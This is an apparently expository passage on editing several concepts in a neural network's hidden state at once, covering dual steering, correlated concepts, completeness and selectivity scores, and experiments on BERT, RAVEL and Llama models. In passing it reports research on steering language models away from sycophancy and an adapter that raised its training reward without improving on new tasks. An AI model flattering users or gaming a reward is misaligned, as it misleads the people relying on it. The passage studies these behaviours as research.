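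Park and colleagues prove the theorem for one probe, but the same argument works for several. At the minimum, the gradient must be perpendicular to every step that leaves all the constrained readings unchanged, so it is a combination of their normals:

φ(z′) = φ(z) + Σaᵢwᵢ.

The amounts aᵢ are the values that bring each target concept to its intended reading and keep the held readings fixed. This extension follows from the argument but is not a result in the paper, whose experiments steer one concept at a time.

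For a small edit, φ(z′) − φ(z) is approximately Hδ, where H is the covariance matrix of the output vectors under the current probabilities. Dual steering is then the general formula with M = H⁻¹, so steps that hardly affect the output count as short. A larger edit needs many small steps, with a new H for each. If a few tokens have almost all the probability, H is nearly singular, so Park and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix. For the language model, they also speed up the calculation by using only the 20,000 or so most likely tokens.

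#### What the theorem guarantees about side effects

A second part of the theorem gives conditions under which dual steering also minimises side effects. It assumes that some tokens form pairs that differ only in the concept, such as "father" and "mother", while others, such as "friend", are neutral. The probability of "mother" must equal the probability of "female" times the total probability of the pair. The probe must also give the right probability for the concept in every state. Under these assumptions, dual steering disturbs the probabilities of the pairs and the neutral tokens as little as possible. With several concepts, the vocabulary would have to divide this way for all of them at once, which is a much stronger assumption.

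Park and colleagues tested dual steering on two models. In Gemma-3-4B, a language model, they changed verb forms and switched English words to French. In MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images, they changed the colours, shapes and objects that a caption called for. They compared dual steering with ordinary steering at settings where both gave the target concept the same probability.

Dual steering generally kept more probability on the relevant pairs, disturbed the other probabilities less and preserved their ranking better. For example, ordinary steering of a caption from "cat" to "dog" temporarily ranked a picture of both animals first. Adding the difference of mean hidden states also preserved the other probabilities well for several concepts, but could change their ranking considerably.

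The assumption about the probe did not hold in these tests. At the same probe reading, states from dual steering typically gave the target concept a lower probability than real inputs did. The method is prone to this when the probe is imperfect because it minimises the total change in the output for the wanted reading, and that total includes the intended change.

An output-based distance is also the wrong choice for the doctor, who wants to know how the verdict changes once the findings are right. Minimising that distance would select the edit that corrects the findings while changing the verdict as little as possible.

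### Should a correlated concept stay fixed or follow?

The case for holding correlated concepts fixed is that a user who asks for one change should get only that change. Holding them fixed also stops mistakes from spreading. In the doctor's case, a wrong correction of 6 to edema would shift effusion by 4.5 if effusion followed. Some correlations are also accidents of the data. Edema might go together with support devices such as tubes because very ill patients often have both, but correcting edema should not make the network fail to detect a visible tube.

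The case for letting correlated concepts change with the corrected one is that a correction carries information about related concepts. Using that information saves the user work, as the bird experiments show, and keeps the hidden state closer to the states the network normally produces.

The two sides agree about concepts the user has checked. Gaussian conditioning uses everything known, so if the doctor can see the effusion, its reading belongs among the constraints. They disagree only about concepts nobody has checked, where the best choice depends on how the concepts are related and why the user is making the edit.

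#### A cause and its symptom

Edema and pneumonia both make the lungs look opaque on an X-ray. Suppose their readings are independent, each with a variance of 1, and the opacity reading is their sum plus noise with a variance of 1. If the doctor lowers edema by 2 and leaves opacity free, a covariance-weighted edit also lowers opacity by 2 and doesn't change pneumonia. If the doctor can see that the lungs are opaque and holds that reading fixed, the same correction raises pneumonia by 1. The best edit here holds opacity fixed and lets pneumonia change, because something other than edema now has to explain the opacity.

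The answer changes if the doctor asks what the network would conclude about a patient who had never had edema. Opacity should then fall along with edema. But removing the opacity from the picture would not cure the edema, so correcting edema should change opacity and not the reverse. Covariances cannot express this because they are symmetric. Marcou and colleagues mention causal concept graph models, which instead pass a correction along the arrows of a causal graph.

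#### Two synonyms

If one probe detects "edema" and another detects "fluid in the lung tissue", changing one reading while holding the other fixed creates a contradiction. With a correlation of 0.99 between the readings, it also makes the edit 7.1 times as large, in standard deviations, as when the second reading is free to change. Letting the second reading follow the first is clearly better here. The covariance-weighted edit moves the second reading by 99% as much as the first if their variances are equal. The Euclidean edit does this only if the probe normals are also similar, which is not guaranteed for probes trained on different examples.

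Letting one concept follow the other doesn't remove an existing disagreement between their readings. If the two readings start at 3 and 1, lowering the first to −3 takes the second to about −5. It is simpler to give both the same target or merge them into one concept.

#### Warmth without sycophancy

Making a language model warm but not sycophantic requires breaking the correlation between the two concepts. Steering Llama 2 against sycophancy alone also made it much less warm, so the edit has to either set a target for warmth or hold it fixed, even though Ogasawara and colleagues found almost no examples in the warm, non-sycophantic region of the hidden state.

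The data may partly explain the empty region. The researchers generated answers to 1,000 prompts at five levels of warmth, from very cold to very warm, keeping the facts, the recommendations and the degree of agreement with the user the same. They used only the two extremes to find the warmth direction. The sycophancy examples came from a separate dataset, which was not designed to vary warmth independently.

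Ogasawara and colleagues think some examples show both traits despite this design. They report that highly sycophantic and very cold examples stay close together after the change to concept coordinates, and they see this as consistent with the loss of warmth. But if sycophancy and coldness were close together, steering away from sycophancy should make the model warmer.

One could collect warm answers that clearly disagree with the user and see where their hidden states lie. If these states form a separate group, their probe readings would make realistic targets, and including them when estimating Σ would reduce the distance to the combination of warmth and disagreement. If they are mixed in with the states of sycophantic answers, the layer may not separate warmth from sycophancy well enough for any edit there to produce one without the other.

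## How to test whether a joint edit worked

An exact joint edit always produces the target readings on the probes used to compute it, because the calculation requires those readings. Checking them afterwards can reveal a software error or incompatible targets, but it doesn't show that the concepts themselves have changed. In Rayworld, the simulated plane with two discs, Brodjian and colleagues got exactly the readings they asked for, but the predicted image hardly changed.

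Testing a joint edit means checking that the editing probes give the requested readings, that independently trained probes give matching readings, and that the network's output changes as the new concept values imply. Suppose two numbers in a hidden state both record edema, and in real X-rays they always rise and fall together. The editing probe reads only the first number, while the later layers use only the second. The edit then changes only the first number, so the probe gives the requested reading but the network's output stays the same. A second probe that weights both numbers equally would show only half the requested change. But a second probe that also reads only the first number would give the same reading as the editing probe, so the output has to be tested separately.

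### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, check edits with validation probes trained separately from the editing probes. If both kinds of probe were trained on the same examples, they might share accidental errors. And if two concepts usually occur together in the data, a probe for one may partly detect the other, making an edit appear to have side effects that never happened. The researchers therefore train the validation probes on separate examples and drop some of these until the two concepts are independent. They leave the correlations in the editing probes' data because people who edit networks in practice often cannot remove them.

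Let P̂ be the validation probe's probabilities for the values of the target concept after the edit, and P* the probabilities that a perfect edit would give. The distance TV between them is half the sum of the absolute differences. Then

completeness = 1 − TV(P̂, P*).

If the edit is meant to give the concept a new value, P* puts all the probability on that value, so completeness is the probability the validation probe assigns to it. If the edit is meant to erase a concept with k possible values, P* is uniform, and multiplying the distance by k/(k − 1) keeps the score between 0 and 1.

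For a concept that should stay the same, with probabilities P before the edit and P̂ after it,

selectivity = 1 − TV(P̂, P)/m,

where m is the largest distance that any edit could produce from P. For a yes-or-no concept with probability p, m is the larger of p and 1 − p. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 2CS/(C + S), which is low whenever either of them is low. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its reliability is close to zero.

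Suppose validation probes in the doctor's toy case gave the same readings as the editing probes. The edit for edema alone has a completeness of 0.95. It lowers the probability of effusion from 0.88 to 0.27, so its selectivity for effusion is 1 − 0.61/0.88 = 0.31, and its reliability is 0.46. The joint edit leaves effusion unchanged and has a completeness of 0.95 for edema and 0.88 for fracture. The fracture edit hit its target, because the doctor asked for a reading of 2, which means a probability of 0.88. For edits with chosen targets, P* should therefore be the requested probability instead of 1.

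### Changing one property in BERT

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. In a sentence such as "the boy with the keys … the door", BERT should give "locks" a higher probability than "lock". The edit changes whether the hidden state encodes the subject ("boy") as singular or plural, and it should leave the encoded number of the noun just before the gap ("keys") unchanged. They took the sentences from Wikipedia and used 40% to train the validation probes, 40% to train the editing probes and 20% for the test.

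The table gives the results in the last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength.

| Method | How it edits | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves the state across linear boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | One gradient step against a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Several attacks against a nonlinear probe | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
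| PGD | Many gradient steps against a nonlinear probe | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Iterative nullspace projection | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases a subspace found by adversarial training | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Making an edit stronger generally raised its completeness and lowered its selectivity, and no method reached the top score on both. The three gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12, which may mean that BERT encodes the subject's number more linearly in its later layers. FGSM and PGD achieved the best balance of completeness and selectivity in layer 4, and no method did better in any other layer.

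The selectivity scores depend on a fairly weak probe. The validation probe for the subject was right 99.4% of the time, but the one for the other noun was right only 88.4% of the time. About 82% of those nouns in the test data are singular, so always guessing singular would do nearly as well. Switching from nonlinear to linear validation probes also changed the results, making the linear methods look less selective and the two erasure methods look more complete.

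AlterRep has a completeness of 1.00 and INLP only 0.33, although both use the same classifiers. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure produces states unlike any in the validation probes' training data, since no English sentence has a subject without a number. Joint edits can cause the same problem when they produce a combination of concepts that rarely occurs. A poor score may then mean either that the edit failed or that the validation probe is unreliable on such unfamiliar states.

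The last-layer edits also changed BERT's choice of verb. Without edits, BERT chose the right form 98.6% of the time. With AlterRep at most strengths, accuracy fell almost to zero, so BERT nearly always chose the form that fits the new number. The gradient methods matched this only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting. Probe readings and outputs should agree most easily in the last layer, because BERT predicts the word directly from that layer's hidden state.

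The experiment changes one yes-or-no property and measures one other, so it doesn't test a joint edit. It can't show whether an edit can reach two targets together while leaving a third concept unchanged.

### Changing one attribute of a city

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure the same two qualities on a model's answers instead of on probes. Their benchmark covers five types of entity, including 3,552 cities with six attributes each, such as country, language and continent. To test a method for finding the "continent" part of a hidden state, they take that part from the state for Tokyo and put it into the state for Paris. The model should then answer that Paris is in Asia but still answer that people there speak French.

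The Cause score is the share of questions about the target attribute on which the answer changes to the other entity's value. The Iso score is the share of questions about other attributes on which the answer stays correct. The overall score is the average of the two. The table gives the overall score for Llama 2 7B, first on entities and then on question wordings that were not in the training data.

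| What the edit replaces | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| The whole hidden state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| A subspace found with adversarial linear probes | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| A subspace trained to change the target answer | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| A subspace trained to change it and keep the other answers | 60.1% | 65.6% |

If the model answers every question correctly beforehand, an edit that does nothing scores 50%, the average of a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 100%. The probe-based subspace therefore does no better on this measure than leaving the model alone. A harmonic mean would have given an edit that does nothing a score of zero.

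The last row shows the multi-task method the paper introduces. It differs from the row above only in its training objective, which includes the attributes that should stay fixed. It scores 4 to 8 points higher, which is good evidence for explicitly stating the concepts to hold fixed, as a joint edit does.

All five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude. The first pair is unsurprising, but latitude and longitude are only weakly related across cities. Both are given in degrees, which may be why the model does not represent them separately. When an edit fails on such a pair, a better solver may not help.

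Like the BERT experiment, RAVEL changes one attribute at a time.

### Why a readable direction may barely affect the output

A probe finds whatever information predicts the concept, but the later layers may not use it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gives an example involving conflicting instructions, such as requests for both JSON and plain text. The direction that best separated the examples reached a steering score of only 0.156, while the average of four separate probe directions reached 0.530.

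Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break the effect of a small edit v into three factors. Let r be 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others, and let Jv be the change that the edit causes in each word's output score. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so a word gains probability only if its score rises more than the average does. Summing over the concept's words gives a covariance, and the change in their total probability is approximately

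SD(Jv) × SD(r) × Corr(r, Jv),

where all three statistics weight each word by its current probability.

The first factor, capacity, measures how strongly the edit affects the output. The second, responsiveness, equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the current probability of the concept's words. Responsiveness is 0.5 when P is 50% and about 0.1 when P is 1%, so the same edit has much less effect in a context where those words are unlikely. The third, alignment, measures whether the change favours the concept's words over others.

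Across four language models and 50 concepts, low capacity cut the effect by 84%, low responsiveness cut it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it. At any one state, the models' outputs were sensitive to only about 23 to 47 directions, roughly 1% of the dimensions, and these directions changed with the context. Differences of class means had 26% more capacity than linear probe directions, which helps explain why differences of class means often steer better.

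Shafran and Geva then trained "causal probes", whose normals must lie in a subspace of 128 directions that strongly affect the output on average. Steering scores, which combine concept presence with fluency, improved by 17% on Llama, 23% on Mistral, 57% on Qwen and 118% on Gemma. Typical concept-detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, so most of the information the ordinary probes used was also available in directions that strongly affect the output.

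These experiments steer one concept at a time, and a joint edit with causal probes might suffer from overlap between the probes' directions. Two random directions have a typical cosine of 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions and 0.09 in 128. A cosine of 0.09 is still small, but the probes for related concepts may be much closer together when they share only 128 dimensions.

#### Editing without a probe

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, avoid the mismatch by taking the direction from the output itself. To change a subject from singular to plural, their method, HDMI, raises the score of "are" and lowers the score of "is". In the last layer, where the scores are linear in the hidden state, this adds a multiple of

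g(are) − g(is),

the difference between the two words' output vectors.

On the same kind of agreement sentences, but with Llama-3-8B, HDMI had a completeness of 0.94, a selectivity of 0.81 and a reliability of 0.87, compared with a reliability of 0.77 for AlterRep and less than 0.5 for the gradient methods. HDMI was also the most reliable on most of the other grammar tasks, though on one of them its selectivity fell to 0.47 and FGSM did far better.

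With HDMI, the model's preference between "is" and "are" is the circular test. The edit changes that preference by construction, so the change is not evidence that the edit worked. The validation probes are the only independent check in the paper, which does not score generated text. Even their agreement is hard to interpret in the last layer, because a probe for the subject's number can detect which verb the model is about to produce.

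In one of the paper's examples, a sentence about a boy who took "his own bag", a variant of HDMI changed "his" to "her" and the next sentence began with "She", but the subject was still "the boy".

HDMI's directions would also fit into the joint formula. The log-odds between two words are a linear function of the last hidden state, so the difference between the two words' output vectors could serve as a row of W without training a probe. This works only for concepts that can be expressed as a choice between particular next words, which rules out edema in an image classifier and probably warmth in a conversation.

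### A test for joint edits

Every target and every held concept needs its own result, because an average can hide a failure. When Ogasawara and colleagues used plain addition to make Llama 2 less sycophantic and warmer, sycophancy fell by 33.5 points, as intended, but warmth fell by 31.5 points instead of rising. The average movement in the intended direction is +1 point, which makes it look as if the edit did almost nothing. Reporting how often an edit meets all its requirements at once is also useful. If ten independent requirements are each met 90% of the time, all ten are met together only 35% of the time.

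The held concepts should include whatever the edit is most likely to damage. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) makes this point about edits against sycophancy, which may also stop a model from changing its answer when there is good reason to. The selectivity score should exclude free concepts, since the user has allowed them to change.

Validation probes are most useful when the editing probes overlap strongly. Small estimation errors in the editing probes can then halve an edit's true effect, even though the edit satisfies those probes exactly. Validation probes with independent errors would reveal the shortfall. They should be trained on data in which all the constrained concepts are independent, which becomes harder to arrange with each added concept.

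#### Random edits for comparison

Any large enough change to a hidden state changes the output, so the joint edit has to outperform a random edit of equal length. Sadeghi and Becker show how much this comparison can alter a conclusion. They steered three models towards "I don't know" on trivia questions and compared the results with those of steering in random directions that disturbed unrelated text equally.

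| Effect of steering | Towards "I don't know" | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain wrong answers that became abstentions, in percentage points | +44, +30, +18 | +7, +9, +1 |
| Wrong answers that became correct, where the model sometimes knew the answer | 11%, 3%, 3% | 6%, 6%, 9% |

Only the first effect clearly depends on the direction. Without the comparison, the second might have looked like evidence that steering helped the models recall facts. Similarly, one of the trained adapters in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* raised its reward during training but did no better on 12 new tasks than a random direction of the same size.

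Comparing the joint edit only with a random edit of the same length makes the test too easy. Shafran and Geva found that differences of class means had 90% more capacity than random directions, so a random edit of equal length disturbs the output less. A second random edit should disturb unrelated text as much as the joint edit does, as in Sadeghi and Becker's experiment. A third could use the joint formula with requested changes of the same sizes but random signs, rescaled to the joint edit's length. This edit also lies in the span of the probe normals, so it tests whether the particular request matters. *SteerCheck* (2026) uses a similar comparison with randomised signs for single directions.

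#### Number, overlap and order

To find out when joint edits fail, one has to vary the number of concepts and their overlap separately. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) tests changes to language, compliance with harmful requests and brevity both singly and in combination, which shows how much each added change worsens the result. To test overlap, one could choose pairs of concepts with cosines near 0, 0.5 and 0.9, and request both changes in the same direction and in opposite directions.

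More overlap also makes an opposing edit longer, so the edit might fail because of its length. Scaling up the edit for a perpendicular pair to the same length would show whether length alone causes the failure.

Reversing the order of the concepts should not change the result of an exact joint edit, so in that case it only checks for software errors. It also tests the editing method when edits are sequential, use gradient descent that stops early, or are spread over several layers, because order can then affect the result.

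#### Outputs that can tell success from failure

The doctor's original request would make a poor test because the classifier should output "abnormal" both before the edit, when the findings are edema and effusion, and after it, when they are fracture and effusion. An edit that did nothing would therefore pass. Setting all three findings to absent is a better test because the output should change to "normal", provided the network has detected no other abnormality.

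Language models' multiple-choice answers can mislead. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built steering directions from questions with lettered answers and then reassigned the letters. The edit favoured the old letters more than the intended answers. Ogasawara and colleagues used question sets in which the answer that shows the trait is randomly A or B, which guards against a simple preference for one letter.

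Generated text needs a coherence check before anyone scores the concepts. In one setting in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, an automatic check gave a score of 0.276 although 98.3% of the texts were repetition loops. Broader damage is also easy to miss. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) notes that AxBench, a benchmark with 500 steering targets, tests for side effects only in fluency and instruction following.

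Another test is to feed the generated text back into the unedited model and probe the new hidden states, as *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) does for tense and aspect. The vector was not added to these states, so the edit can affect the probe results only through the text.

### Which parts published studies have tested

The studies below cover different parts of this test.

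| Study | What it edits | How it measures success | What it varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canby and colleagues | One of two properties | Validation probes, choice of verb | Method, strength, layer |
| Khorasani and colleagues | One property | Validation probes | Method, task, model |
| Huang and colleagues | One attribute, with the others held | Answers about every attribute | Method, layer |
| Brodjian and colleagues | One or two Othello pieces, with the other squares held | Predicted moves | Number of pieces, training of the network |
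| Pan and colleagues | One or two values, with the others protected | A language model's comparisons | Number of values, model |
| Ogasawara and colleagues | Two traits | Answers for each trait | Order, overlap |
| Ghasemi and colleagues | One to three traits | A language model's scores | Number of traits, order |
| Oozeer and colleagues | One to three attributes | A separate classifier and a language model's scores | Number of attributes |

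The first two studies use validation probes, but neither edits two properties together. Most of the studies of several traits or values test the model's answers without first checking the edit with probes. Testing the answers is more important, but a failure there doesn't show whether the edit failed to change the concept or the change had no effect on later layers.

Oozeer and colleagues come closest to checking both, since their separate classifier works much like a validation probe. With three attributes, the classifier and the language model often gave different results for which steering method was better. This is weak evidence that readings are least trustworthy for edits that change the most concepts.

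RAVEL's data would allow a fuller test with little extra work. One could give Paris the continent of one city and the language of another, then ask the model for Paris's continent, language and time zone. Huang and colleagues found that language and continent can be separated, so a failure on this pair would suggest a problem with the joint edit.
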